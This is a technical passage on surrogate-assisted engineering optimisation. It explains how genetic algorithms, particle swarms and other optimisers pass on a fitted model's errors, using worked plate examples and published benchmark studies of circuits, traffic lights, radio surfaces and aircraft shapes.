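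Pre-selection has a further advantage for problems with constraints, although these test functions had none. Prediction errors can waste a true test on an overrated design or leave an underrated one untested, but parents are chosen only by their true test results. The 3.9 mm plate would rank near the top and be tested, but it would fail at 25.6 MPa and would not become a parent, provided that a passing plate was available to replace it. However, pre-selection used 12 true tests per generation instead of six, so the budget covered about half as many generations.

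Jin's survey also describes shortcuts that don't use a fitted model. In fitness inheritance, the program estimates a child's score from its parents' scores. In fitness imitation, it tests one design from each group of similar designs and uses the result to estimate the scores of the rest. Inheritance is risky near a constraint, because a child just over the limit can inherit a good score from two parents just inside it.

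A more cautious approach is to use the surrogate only to choose the first population or to guide crossover and mutation. Those steps are otherwise mostly random, so even a rough surrogate should usually improve them. True tests still decide which designs survive. According to Jin, however, this approach may save few true tests.

### When surrogate error helps

In *Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation*, Ong, Zhou and Lim (2006) named two opposite effects of surrogate error. Dudy Lim's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Optimization for Computationally Expensive Problems* (2009), explains both. The curse is that the search stalls or ends at a false optimum. The blessing is that a wrong surrogate sometimes leads to a better design than the true function would, because it smooths away small dips where the search would otherwise get stuck.

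A function with one variable shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x² + 10 − 10cos(2πx)

The one-dimensional Rastrigin function, f(x) = 10 + x² − 10 cos(2πx), has its lowest value of 0 at x = 0, but it also has a dip near each of the other whole numbers within a few units of zero. A search that starts near 3 and only moves downhill on the true function stops at a value of about 9. If an engineer tests the function at the whole numbers from −5 to 5, the results are exactly x², so a parabola fitted to them is x². This surrogate is wrong by 20 halfway between the test points, but its only dip is at zero, so a downhill search on it goes straight to the true optimum.

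Lim illustrates the two effects with two surrogates for one rugged function. A spline, a flexible curve that passes through every tested point, has a false optimum where the search would probably end. A low-order polynomial misses the detail and guides the search past the local dips. Lim also notes that surrogate errors can keep a population more varied, which helps when the engineer wants a range of trade-offs.

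The benefit of smoothing depends on the function's overall trend leading to the best design. If the function above had a narrow dip down to −50 at x = 3.5, the parabola would be the same and would still lead the search to zero. Jin notes that smoothing works if it removes the local optima and leaves the global one in place, but that it is hard to build a surrogate that does this. Jin considers it more realistic to start with a coarse model and refine it as the search proceeds.

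It is also hard to predict which effect will dominate, so Lim's method runs two local searches from each starting design, one on a combination of several surrogates and the other on a smoothing polynomial. Because the method uses surrogates only in these local searches, the surrounding evolutionary search keeps its theoretical guarantee of eventually reaching the global optimum. That guarantee holds only with unlimited time, so it is of little use to an engineer with a few hundred tests.

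Lim's argument concerns the objective and is weaker for a constraint. Suppose the stress in a plate rises sharply over a narrow range of hole positions near a rib. A smooth surrogate would remove that peak and make the dangerous positions appear safe. Smoothing can help the search reach a promising region, but somebody still has to test whether the design found there is feasible.

### A power converter in *EngiBench*

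In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) tested a genetic algorithm on a frozen surrogate of an electronic circuit that converts one direct-current voltage to another. The circuit has five switches, four diodes, three inductors and six capacitors in a fixed layout, and the algorithm varied settings such as the capacitances. The two objectives were the gain, which relates the output voltage to the input, and the ripple, which is the fluctuation left in the output.

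When objectives conflict, the solution is a Pareto front, a set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for such problems, keeps the designs that no other design beats and tries to spread them along the front. Each design on the front was selected because it scored better than others with a similar trade-off, so the selection effect can inflate scores along the whole front instead of the score of a single design.

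Felten and colleagues trained separate neural networks for gain and ripple. They tuned the settings carefully and combined several networks into ensembles to reduce random variation. They then ran NSGA-II on the networks and re-simulated the resulting designs in the circuit simulator NgSpice. In all ten runs the predicted front diverged sharply from the simulated one, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution.

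They attribute the failure largely to the ripple, which has extreme values that the network couldn't fit well even after they took logarithms. The gain was smoother. The same kind of surrogate had matched simulated fronts in earlier work on turbomachinery, so the result doesn't show that neural surrogates are generally unsuitable. It also doesn't show how much the genetic algorithm contributed to the failure, because no other optimiser searched the same networks. An engineer could avoid this surrogate, because one simulation takes about 0.66 seconds and 10,000 would take less than two hours on a single machine.

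### CMA-ES on offline benchmarks

*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for CMA-ES on six tasks from Design-Bench, a set of problems in which the search can't run new true tests. In each run, CMA-ES searched a frozen surrogate and returned 128 designs, which the researchers scored with the benchmark's true test. They ranked the 128 scores and averaged the results over eight runs. Higher scores are better, and most lie between 0 and 1.

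| Task | Best design in the data | Best of the 128 | 75th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 1.915 | −0.001 | −0.047 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.685 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.378 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | 0.439 | 0.944 | 0.633 | 0.546 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA) | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| ChEMBL (drug molecules) | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

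In the Ant task, which is to choose the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot, the best of the 128 returned designs was far better than anything in the data, but about three-quarters of them scored roughly zero or less. The best score also varied a great deal between runs, by 0.909 either side of the average. An engineer who could test all 128 designs would probably do very well, but would probably get a very poor robot if they could build only one, chosen at random.

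On the other robot, D'Kitty, even the best of the 128 designs was worse than one already in the data. On TF Bind 8, which seeks a DNA sequence that binds strongly to a given protein, the median design beat the best in the data. The sequences are eight letters long, so only 65,536 are possible, which may keep the search closer to the training data.

Dao and colleagues also trained surrogates whose predictions are less sensitive to small changes in their weights. This made little difference to CMA-ES's results on the robot tasks. The median Ant design's score rose from −0.047 to −0.041, and the best D'Kitty design's score rose from 0.723 to 0.725, still well below the 0.884 in the data.

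## Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation stores the best designs found so far and uses them to steer every particle, so an overrated design can affect the whole swarm at the next step without being copied. A genetic algorithm needs several generations of copying to spread such a design.

### The update rules

A particle's position x is a design, and its velocity v is the change that the program makes to that design at each step. The program updates both, one design variable at a time:

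v_new = w·v + c₁u₁(p − x) + c₂u₂(g − x)

x_new = x + v_new

The personal best, p, is the design with the lowest penalised objective that the particle has visited. The global best, g, is the one with the lowest that any particle has visited. The inertia weight w sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps. The acceleration coefficients c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the particle accelerates towards p and g, and u₁ and u₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. After each move, the program scores the new design and stores it as p if it scores lower than the old p, and also as g if it scores lower than the old g.

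*Explicit pore pre-conditioning and inverse design of amorphous nanoporous carbon* (2026) runs 16 particles for 25 steps, with an inertia weight w of 0.7 and both acceleration coefficients at 1.5. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (Harispe, Gerard and Kler, 2026) uses 50 particles and coefficients of 2, and draws w at random between 0 and 1 at every update to keep the swarm varied.

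### How a stored best passes on an error

In the plate example, the limit is 20 MPa, and the fitted line accepts plates down to 3.83 mm although the true minimum is 5 mm. Suppose one particle has found the 3.83 mm plate, which is now the global best. Another particle is at 6 mm with zero velocity, and its personal best is also 6 mm. If both coefficients are 1.5 and both random numbers are 0.5, its next move is:

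v_new = 0.7 × 0 + 0.75 × (6 − 6) + 0.75 × (3.83 − 6) = −1.63

x_new = 6 − 1.63 = 4.37

The true stress at 4.37 mm is 22.9 MPa, so a single step has taken the particle from a safe design to an unsafe one. The line predicts 19.1 MPa, so the program charges no penalty and stores the 4.37 mm plate as the particle's new personal best. It overwrites the 6 mm plate, the particle's only record of a design that truly passes. With the same random numbers and a penalty weight of 1, the next two steps are:

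| Step | Thickness (mm) | Predicted stress (MPa) | True stress (MPa) | Penalised score | Personal best (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.37 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 4.51 | 4.37 |
| 3 | 3.66 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 3.95 | 3.66 |

The particle overshoots, turns back and begins to circle the 3.83 mm plate.

With w = 0.7, less than 3 per cent of an old velocity remains after ten steps, but a stored best keeps its full pull until the program finds a design with a better prediction. No such design exists here, because the surrogate is frozen and 3.83 mm is its optimum. The program also never runs a true test that could expose the error. *Particle swarm optimization of divertor targets for heat load control* (2025) raises a similar concern about noisy scores, since a lucky reading can also become a stored best.

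The particles usually end up close together, which can look like confirmation that they have found a good design. Bhatnagar, Comerford and Banaeizadeh (2023), in *Physics Informed Neural Networks for Modeling of 3D Flow-Thermal Problems*, consider this an advantage because the engineer gets a small region to simulate in detail instead of a single design. That helps if the region contains a good design, but a tight cluster around 3.83 mm would not include the 5 mm plate.

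In *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) used a particle swarm to search for traffic-light timings for Málaga, Stockholm and Paris. They used frozen neural networks to score up to 30,000 plans per search, and ran only the final plan from each search through the traffic simulator. Lower scores are better, and random plans average about 1.15. Results improved as the training set grew from 1,000 plans to a million, but some of the returned plans had true scores in the tens or even hundreds. By the paper's formula, a score above 100 means that fewer than a third of the vehicles reached their destinations.

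Updating a stored best only requires knowing which of two designs is better. The rank correlations that Harada and colleagues report for Málaga imply that networks trained on 1,000 plans ranked about 63 per cent of random pairs correctly, and that networks trained on a million plans ranked about 90 per cent correctly.

### Particles at the bounds

A move can also take a particle outside the bounds. If the particle at 2.83 mm moved down by another 1.5 mm, it would reach 1.33 mm, below the 2 mm bound. The simplest fix is clamping, which puts the particle on the bound it has crossed. *Explicit pore pre-conditioning and inverse design of amorphous nanoporous carbon* describes a version that also sets the velocity in that variable to zero.

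Clamping gathers particles on the edges of the design space, where training data are sparse. Suppose the program limits each velocity to a fifth of the variable's range. A particle at a random position, moving at that limit in every variable, has a 20 per cent chance of crossing a bound in each. With ten variables, it has an 89 per cent chance of crossing at least one bound, in which case clamping puts it exactly on an edge.

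If the surrogate overrates such a design, the particle can get stuck. Suppose the personal and global bests are both 2 mm thick, and clamping has just set the particle's thickness to 2 mm and its velocity to zero. All three terms in the velocity update are then zero, so the thickness stays at 2 mm until another particle finds a better design with a different thickness.

*Particle Swarm Optimization and gravitational wave data analysis* (2010) describes two alternatives. Reflecting walls reverse the particle's velocity. Invisible walls let the particle leave, and the program doesn't score it until it returns. Invisible walls tended to work best in that study, which didn't involve a surrogate. *Handling boundary constraints for numerical optimization by particle swarm flying in periodic search space* surrounds the design space with copies of itself, so a 1.33 mm plate would get the score of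 an 11.33 mm plate. Invisible walls and periodic copies avoid piling particles on the edges, but they make it harder to reach a best design that lies on a bound.

Harispe and colleagues clamp particles and then send them back at 70 per cent of their speed. Their swarm designs a device that injects one liquid into another to form droplets of a chosen size. The device must drip rather than produce a jet, and a set of neural networks predicts which it will do. Besides penalties based on the networks' predictions, the swarm's objective includes a charge for approaching the bounds:

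charge = ½(|2a − 1|³ + |2b − 1|³)

Here a and b are two of the five design variables, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0 if both are in the middle of their ranges and 1 if both are at a bound. If one is in the middle and the other is at 0.1 or 0.9, the penalty is 0.26. It depends only on the design's position, so an error in the surrogate cannot remove it. However, it also applies to good designs near the bounds.

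Before retraining the networks, the researchers simulated about 200 designs from regions where predictions of droplet size disagreed. At least 18 of 20 networks had predicted that each design would drip, but only about 140 did.

Training the surrogate on designs at the edges of the search space can make its predictions there much more reliable. Bhatnagar and colleagues fitted a surrogate to 13 simulated designs for cooling a computer chip, including all eight corners of a design space with three variables. Their swarm maximised the chip's power, with penalties for exceeding limits on predicted temperature and pressure drop. In simulation, the design it returned met both limits. This is only one design, and the number of simulations needed grows quickly with the number of variables, since a space with ten variables has 1,024 corners.

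### Slowing the spread and testing the stored bests

Harispe and colleagues use a single global best, g, so that one particle's improvement reaches all the others immediately, but this also spreads errors just as fast. In a ring neighbourhood, each particle replaces g with the best design stored by itself and its two neighbours. A neighbour has to store a similar design before it can draw the next particle towards it, so an overrated design reaches at most two more particles per step. In a swarm of 50, it takes at least 25 steps to affect the particle on the opposite side of the ring. On a frozen surrogate, this only postpones the failure, but the delay is more useful if the program runs true tests in the meantime.

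The natural design to test is the global best. For the 3.83 mm plate, the test gives 26.1 MPa, and the program can replace the predicted score with the true one. But the particle in the example has also stored a 3.66 mm plate with a score of 3.95, which could now become the global best. The program therefore has to refit the surrogate and rescore every stored design. The refitted straight line is 34.23 − 2.574x. It predicts 24.8 MPa for the 3.66 mm plate and raises its score to 8.47, so the 6 mm plate, with a score of 6, is now better. If the program kept the old score of 3.95, no plate that truly passes could replace the 3.66 mm one, despite the improved surrogate.

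Starting a new swarm after each refit avoids these out-of-date scores. Koziel and Pietrenko-Dabrowska (2025), in *Globalized parameter tuning of microwave passives by dimensionality-reduced surrogates and multi-fidelity simulations*, run a complete swarm search on each version of the surrogate, simulate the design it returns, and refit. The porous-carbon study instead gives every particle a true test and uses the surrogate only to propose one extra design per step. That design can become the global best only if it beats the current one when tested, so a wrong prediction wastes a test but doesn't draw the swarm towards a bad design.

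Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *Green Optimization*, measured the benefit of updating the surrogate during the search on the Málaga traffic problem. With a surrogate network fitted to 100 random plans and then frozen, the swarm found little or nothing better than the best of those plans. Another version simulated the ten particles with the best predictions in each generation and retrained the network. This swarm kept improving and ended about level with one that simulated all 30,000 plans, in about 4.5 hours instead of 23.

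### A swarm without a global best

Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, tested what happens when the global best is removed. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, which are sheets with a repeating metal pattern that let some radio frequencies through and block others. One target was a band-pass surface, which transmits a band of frequencies between 20 and 30 gigahertz, and the other was a band-stop surface, which blocks such a band. Each pattern is an 18 by 18 grid, and each square is either metal or empty. Symmetry leaves 45 free choices, which give about 35 trillion possible designs.

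A binary swarm handles such choices by turning each velocity v into a probability. The program sets a square to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3v)) and to 0 otherwise. This probability is 50 per cent at v = 0 and 95 per cent at v = 1.

The surrogate was a neural network trained on 8,000 random designs. Its average error on held-out designs was between 0.02 and 0.03. The problem had no constraints, so the danger was a false optimum rather than a false-feasible design. The researchers ran each method 100 times for 30 steps, and counted a run as successful if the true transmission curve of its best design was within 0.1 of the target on average.

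| How the swarm chose its stored bests | Band-stop success (%) | Band-pass success (%) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate score, with a global best | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Surrogate score, personal bests only | 28 | 99 | 36 |
| Physics-informed uncertainty, personal bests only | 23 | 96 | 108 |
| Ensemble uncertainty, personal bests only | 24 | 99 | 390 |
| Staged method with physics-informed uncertainty | 45 | 100 | 158 |
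| Staged method with ensemble uncertainty | 52 | 100 | 444 |
| Simulation of every particle, personal bests only | 79 | 100 | 1,419 |

Most searches that used a global best reached a predicted mismatch below 0.05, but the true mismatch was much larger. The gap was wider for the band-pass target, even though the training data contained more band-pass designs. Xue and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to predict band-pass behaviour too often, including for designs unlike those in its training data.

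Removing the global best raised the success rate from 0 to 99 per cent for band-pass and from 10 to 28 per cent for band-stop. This fits the idea that a false global best had drawn the swarm towards bad designs, but the change also gave each run more chances to succeed. In both versions, the researchers recorded one design per step and simulated the recorded designs afterwards. A global best often stays the same for many steps, whereas the particle with the best current prediction keeps changing. If a run simulated 30 different designs, each with an independent 14 per cent chance of success, it would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. Designs close to the band-pass target were common even among the random ones, so some of the improvement may come from simulating a more varied set.

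Simulating every particle raised band-stop success to 79 per cent, so the surrogate's errors had still been lowering the success rate after the global best was removed. It made almost no difference for band-pass. Because this version also used only personal bests, the experiment doesn't show whether a global best would do any harm if its score were correct.

The physics-informed uncertainty is a check on whether a prediction obeys a known law. The network predicts how much of the wave the surface transmits, T, and how much it reflects, R. Both are complex numbers, with a real and an imaginary part. Because the electromagnetic field has to be continuous across the surface, the correct values satisfy:

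1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T)

The uncertainty is the sum of the amounts by which a prediction violates the two equations. Suppose the network predicts real parts of −0.30 for R and 0.75 for T, and imaginary parts of 0.40 and 0.43. The first equation is then off by 0.05 and the second by 0.03, so the uncertainty is 0.08. The calculation needs no simulation and only one network. On 1,000 held-out designs, its rank correlation with the network's actual errors was between 0.53 and 0.75. Disagreement among an ensemble of ten networks did about equally well. But a prediction can satisfy both equations and still be wrong, because different values can satisfy the same equation. For example, real parts of −0.30 and 0.70 satisfy the first equation, and so do −0.60 and 0.40.

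Choosing the personal bests by uncertainty alone, so that particles moved towards designs the network was unsure about, did no better than choosing them by the surrogate's score. The staged method combined uncertainty with true tests by simulating one particle at each step. For the first ten steps, the particles moved towards uncertain designs. For the next 20, they moved towards all the simulated designs, most strongly towards the best ones. If two steps in a row brought no improvement, the particles went back to uncertain designs until the program found a better design. The network stayed the same, but the designs that attracted the swarm for their performance now had true scores.

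The paper's main reported improvement, from less than 10 to over 50 per cent, is for the ensemble version on the band-stop target. The physics-informed version took about a third of the time and reached 45 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the ensemble version's result. Xue and colleagues did not report a staged run without the uncertainty measure, so the gain may come mainly from the true tests.

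The running times exclude the roughly two months of simulation that produced the training data. The researchers used a faster simulator of their own for the searches. At 1,419 seconds each, 100 searches that simulated every particle would take about 39 hours, so an engineer who had the faster simulator from the start could have done without the surrogate.

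## Experiments that compare the optimisers

The three families of optimiser pass on a surrogate's errors in different ways, but those differences don't show which family returns more bad designs. To measure that, an experiment would have to give every optimiser the same surrogate, constraint handling and number of evaluations, and run the true test on every design returned. Published comparisons usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so a difference between two optimisers' results can have several causes.

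Two claims about frozen surrogates depend on experiments that compare optimisers. The first is that the choice of optimiser hardly matters when the surrogate takes little compute to run, because any competent optimiser can query it enough times to find its optimum. The second is that a design deserves more trust if several optimisers find it.

### A weaker search can look safer

Search strength is how close an optimiser gets to the surrogate's optimum. In the plate example, the fitted line predicts that plates as thin as 3.83 mm will pass, but the true minimum is 5 mm. Suppose a simple optimiser draws n thicknesses at random between 2 and 12 mm and returns the thinnest plate predicted to pass. That plate is false-feasible if at least one draw falls between 3.83 and 5 mm, which is 11.7 per cent of the range. The chance of this is 1 − 0.883ⁿ.

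| Plates drawn (n) | Chance that the returned plate is false-feasible (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 46 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 20 | 92 |
| 50 | 99.8 |

The algorithm, the surrogate and the constraint handling are the same in every row, and only the effort changes. If an experimenter gave one optimiser the equivalent of five draws and another the equivalent of 50, the first would seem much safer, but only because it searches badly. When the five-draw search returns a plate that truly passes, it averages about 6.5 mm thick, 30 per cent thicker than necessary.

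### Three optimisers on the same power-module surrogates

Yeh's power-module study shows a similar effect in a real design problem. Three optimisers searched the same frozen surrogates for designs with low warpage, low ceramic stress and low solder strain. The only restrictions were bounds on three layer thicknesses and a choice of four ceramics. No predicted outcome had a limit, so there was nothing to penalise.

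The three optimisers were the genetic algorithm NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective particle swarm and simplified swarm optimisation, which has no velocities. Simplified swarm optimisation sets each variable of a new design by copying it from one of the best designs found so far (with 40 per cent probability), copying it from the particle's own best (30 per cent), leaving it unchanged (20 per cent) or drawing it at random (10 per cent). Each optimiser had 30 runs of 20,000 surrogate evaluations. Yeh then simulated 13 distinct designs, including the most balanced design and the best design for each objective from a typical run of each optimiser.

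| Optimiser | Predicted stress at its lowest-stress design (MPa) | Simulated stress (MPa) | Underprediction (%) | Final designs with a thickness at a bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified swarm | 9.6 | 13.0 | 26.3 | 82.3 |
| NSGA-II | 9.6 | 12.9 | 26.0 | 68.5 |
| Particle swarm (faulty version) | 15.8 | 18.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

The last column counts a thickness as at a bound if it lies within 1 per cent of its range from either bound. About 6 per cent of random designs would have a thickness at a bound, so the two stronger searches had moved to the edges of the design space and the weaker swarm had stayed away from them.

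The particle swarm was the weakest of the three searches. The surrogate's error was half as large for the swarm as for the other two, but the swarm's lowest-stress design had about 40 per cent more stress in the simulation than theirs. None of the three methods found a better design than the best one in the original database, which had a stress of 10.6 MPa.

The particle swarm performed poorly partly because, as Yeh later found, its program differed from the published algorithm in how it mutated designs and chose which good ones to keep. Correcting these faults raised the swarm's hypervolume, which measures the overall quality of a set of trade-offs, from 0.561 to 1.087, compared with 1.109 for the other two methods. The stress predictions for four designs from the corrected swarm were wrong by 14.0 per cent on average. This figure is not comparable with the 26 per cent error at the lowest-stress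 designs, because Yeh chose the four designs for different objectives.

Changing the mesh can also raise or lower the simulated stress by up to 16 per cent. The stress is averaged over calculation points within 0.1 mm of the ceramic's surface, and a change of mesh or thickness can move a whole layer of points into or out of that zone. The two stronger searches chose nearly identical designs, so the mesh probably affects both equally. The difference between their errors and the particle swarm's is no larger than the mesh effect, so the mesh may account for part of that difference.

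The two stronger methods, the simplified swarm and NSGA-II, at first differed in hypervolume because they reported their results differently. The simplified swarm reported the best designs from its whole run, while NSGA-II reported only its final population. The simplified swarm's hypervolume was higher by 0.005, which was statistically significant over 30 runs, but the difference disappeared when both methods reported the best designs from the whole run.

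The surrogates' accuracy at the designs the optimisers found depended much more on the output being predicted than on the optimiser. Warpage predictions were accurate at all 13 designs. On held-out designs, the surrogates had accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in warpage but only about 31 per cent in ceramic stress.

### When the choice of optimiser matters

Yeh's results partly support the claim that the choice of optimiser hardly matters when the surrogate is quick to evaluate. The two stronger methods, a swarm and a genetic algorithm, tied. In a simpler comparison that combined the three objectives into one, an ordinary genetic algorithm and an ordinary particle swarm beat the simplified swarm by only about 0.02 per cent.

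But the problem had only four variables. Yeh also ran the multi-objective methods with the same settings on standard benchmark functions, without a surrogate, so any difference came from the search alone. On one of these functions, ZDT1, the best possible hypervolume is 0.871. With four variables, NSGA-II reached 0.871 and the simplified swarm 0.867. With 30 variables, NSGA-II still reached 0.868, but the simplified swarm reached only 0.565 and the corrected particle swarm 0.311.

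Yeh attributes the simplified swarm's decline to its random draws. Each variable has a 10 per cent chance of being given a random value, so a new design with four variables has no random values 66 per cent of the time. With 30 variables, this falls to 4 per cent, which makes fine adjustments very difficult. On a surrogate with that many variables, two optimisers with the same budget could therefore stop at quite different designs with quite different errors.

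*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares optimisers on a much wider range of problems. It has 103 aerodynamic design tasks, from two-dimensional wing sections to cars and complete aircraft, and supplies a trained surrogate for each. The methods tested were Bayesian optimisation, a particle swarm, CMA-ES, the gradient-based method L-BFGS-B, and three programs in which a large language model proposes designs. All methods get the same number of evaluations on a task. In one published example, for an aircraft whose wing and body form a single shape, each method gets 3,000 evaluations, and Bayesian optimisation uses 30 of them for its initial sample.

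The ranking of the optimisers changed from task to task. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.013, where 1 means that the optimisers ranked in the same order on both tasks and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. Bayesian optimisation and the particle swarm did best on the delta-wing task and one of the airliner tasks, but they were among the weakest on an uncrewed combat aircraft, where the language-model programs did better.

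A correlation near zero could mean that different optimisers suit different tasks, or that they perform so similarly on each task that their order is due to chance. Fazliani and colleagues found large differences on some tasks, including the combat aircraft, so chance is not the whole explanation. Either way, the ranking on one design problem is a poor guide to the ranking on the next.

The optimisers' ranking also changed during the search. On a scale from 0 (the best optimiser on a task) to 1 (the worst), CMA-ES had a median rank of 0.83 after a fifth of the budget and 0.50 at the end, so stopping every search early would have made it look worse. Bayesian optimisation improved from 0.33 to 0.20, the best final median of the seven optimisers.

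Optimisers given the same number of evaluations can use very different amounts of computing time. On a wing-section task, Bayesian optimisation used between 1,100 and 3,500 processor-hours for 1,000 evaluations, while CMA-ES used 0.2 and the particle swarm used at most 0.1. Bayesian optimisation spent nearly all the extra time choosing designs, since one evaluation of the surrogate takes about a millisecond. In the same time, the swarm could have made more than ten million evaluations. A comparison at equal computing time could therefore favour the swarm, and the extra search would also give it more chances to find the surrogate's errors.

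Most of these rankings compare surrogate scores, so they measure how well each method searches, not how well its designs would do in the true test. For wing sections, Fazliani and colleagues also checked the best designs with XFOIL, an established airflow program. One task minimised drag plus a penalty for broken constraints, averaged over several flight conditions. The surrogate's drag prediction for each method's best design in this task was within 2.7 per cent of XFOIL's.

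Some L-BFGS-B runs on that task ended at infeasible designs. The method follows the local slope and can get stuck before it removes the constraint violation. This failure can be detected without a true test, as can a penalty weight that is too low.

Another task was to maximise the ratio of lift to drag at a single flight condition. The surrogate's prediction was off by about 9 per cent for the best design and by up to 18 per cent for some other designs that the searches tried. Dividing one prediction by another can magnify the error in each, and these designs were near the edge of the region where the surrogate is reliable. Changing the objective thus had a large effect on the surrogate gap, even though the surrogate came from the same program.

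### When every optimiser agrees

If several optimisers searching the same frozen surrogate return the same design, they have probably found the surrogate's optimum, but that design may still perform badly in the true test. Suppose the surrogate's optimum has a 50 per cent chance of being false-feasible, and each of three optimisers has a 90 per cent chance of finding it, whether or not it is false-feasible. If their successes are independent, all three find it 73 per cent of the time in both cases, so their agreement leaves the chance that the design is false-feasible at 50 per cent.

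Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a limited version of the claim in *Surrogate-Assisted Inverse Design of the Power-Law Index*. They designed pipes whose material changes gradually from ceramic at one end to steel at the other, with a number k that sets how the change is spread along the pipe. They trained three neural networks on a database of 336 simulations to predict two vibration frequencies and the pipe's deflection, then froze them. A particle swarm and a genetic algorithm each used 2,400 evaluations of the networks to search for the k that gave a requested frequency, and a grid search tried 501 evenly spaced values.

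All three methods chose a k of 0.23 to 0.24. Gao and colleagues say this agreement supports "algorithmic convergence", which is a reasonable conclusion about the search. With only one variable, the grid search is close to exhaustive. It was also the fastest method, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 0.21 seconds for the swarm.

To check the design, they interpolated between neighbouring simulations in the database and got a frequency within 0.06 per cent of the target. They note that this is not an independent test, because the networks had learned from the same database. For a more demanding check, they removed nearby simulations one at a time, retrained the networks and predicted the missing results. The average error for the same frequency was 0.8 per cent.

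The three methods also agreed in another case, where Gao and colleagues set targets for two frequencies and a deflection that no single value of k could meet. All three searches settled at a k of about 0.52, where the lower frequency was 12.5 instead of the requested 15.0. Their agreement would not have revealed this shortfall, but the surrogate predicted it correctly, so anyone who looked at the predictions would have noticed it.

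In the car task in *ShapeBench*, the optimisers adjusted 20 variables to minimise a car's predicted drag, subject only to bounds on those variables. Every method produced an implausible car with very low predicted drag and a visibly drooping rear. The benchmark's diagnostic report describes one of these cars, designed by a language-model program. Its predicted drag coefficient was 0.065, whereas most new cars have values between about 0.2 and 0.35. Of its 20 variables, 16 were within 5 per cent of a bound, compared with about two if the values were evenly spread.

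Automatic checks confirmed that every variable was within its bounds. The predicted drag also passed, because the check accepted any value from 0 to 1.5. A language model then reviewed the results with images of the air flow and rated the design's physical credibility as low.

The drooping cars have two possible explanations. The surrogate may have been wrong about the drag of such extreme shapes, in which case a better surrogate would help. Or a car with almost no ground clearance at the rear may really have low drag, and the optimisation needed a constraint on clearance, which would be simple to calculate exactly from the car's shape. Fazliani and colleagues recommend adding this constraint, but they could not test the drag predictions because the training simulations came from licensed software that the benchmark doesn't include. The designs are implausible, but nobody has shown how wrong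 their predicted drag is.

Optimisers also agreed on a wrong answer when Yeh used them to tune the settings of the power-module surrogates. Random search, a genetic algorithm, two kinds of swarm and a form of Bayesian optimisation each had 2,000 trial fits to maximise a cross-validation score, which measures how well a surrogate predicts training designs left out of the fit. This score is a proxy for accuracy on new designs, which Yeh measured on the 12 designs kept out of the tuning.

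For ceramic stress, the five search methods scored 0.81 in cross-validation, and a coarse grid of settings from an earlier study scored 0.76. On the 12 new designs, the five methods scored between 0.31 and 0.32 and the grid scored 0.38. The grid also did better on new designs for solder strain, but worse for warpage. The five methods therefore performed similarly, but the method with the lowest cross-validation score did better than all of them on two of the three outputs. Twelve designs are too few to measure the difference precisely. The grid also covered a narrower range of settings, which may have prevented overfitting.

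Agreement between searches is better evidence that a design is good when the searches use different surrogates. If an engineer fits each surrogate to a separate set of simulations and the searches all end at the same design, an error peculiar to one set is less likely to explain the result. The comparison would still not reveal an error that all the surrogates share, for example because every set has a gap in the same region.

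If two optimisers run on the same surrogate return designs with different penalised scores, the one with the worse score has not found the surrogate's optimum.

### Access to true tests

When one optimiser gets more true tests than another, a difference in their results may come from the extra tests rather than the algorithm. The traffic-light study in which Harada and colleagues retrained the surrogate during a swarm search partly separates these effects, because they also ran a genetic algorithm with the same levels of access to the simulator. The task was to set the durations of 190 traffic-light phases in Málaga. It had no explicit constraints, but the score worsened if vehicles failed to reach their destinations. Each search made 30,000 evaluations, by simulator or surrogate, and each version ran 11 times.

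The surrogate network took over after 100 or 8,200 simulated plans. It then either stayed frozen, and only the final plan got a true test, or it learned from ten more true tests in each generation. The numbers of true tests below follow from these settings.

| Version | True tests per run | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 30,000 | Improved steadily | Ended better than the swarm |
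| Frozen after 100 plans | 101 | Little or no improvement on the first plans | Little or no improvement on the first plans |
| Retrained from 100 plans | About 3,100 | Ended about level with the swarm without a surrogate | Improved quickly, then stalled and ended worse than the version without a surrogate |
| Frozen after 8,200 plans | About 8,200 | Ended about level with the swarm without a surrogate | Ended about level with the version without a surrogate |
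| Retrained from 8,200 plans | About 10,400 | Ended about level with the swarm without a surrogate | Ended about level with the version without a surrogate |

When the surrogate was frozen after 100 plans, the genetic algorithm and the swarm performed almost the same, because neither could make progress. The swarm improved greatly when it could test about 3,000 more plans in the simulator, and this improvement came from the extra information rather than the algorithm. However, the genetic algorithm stalled with the same access to the simulator, although it was the stronger optimiser when the simulator scored every plan.

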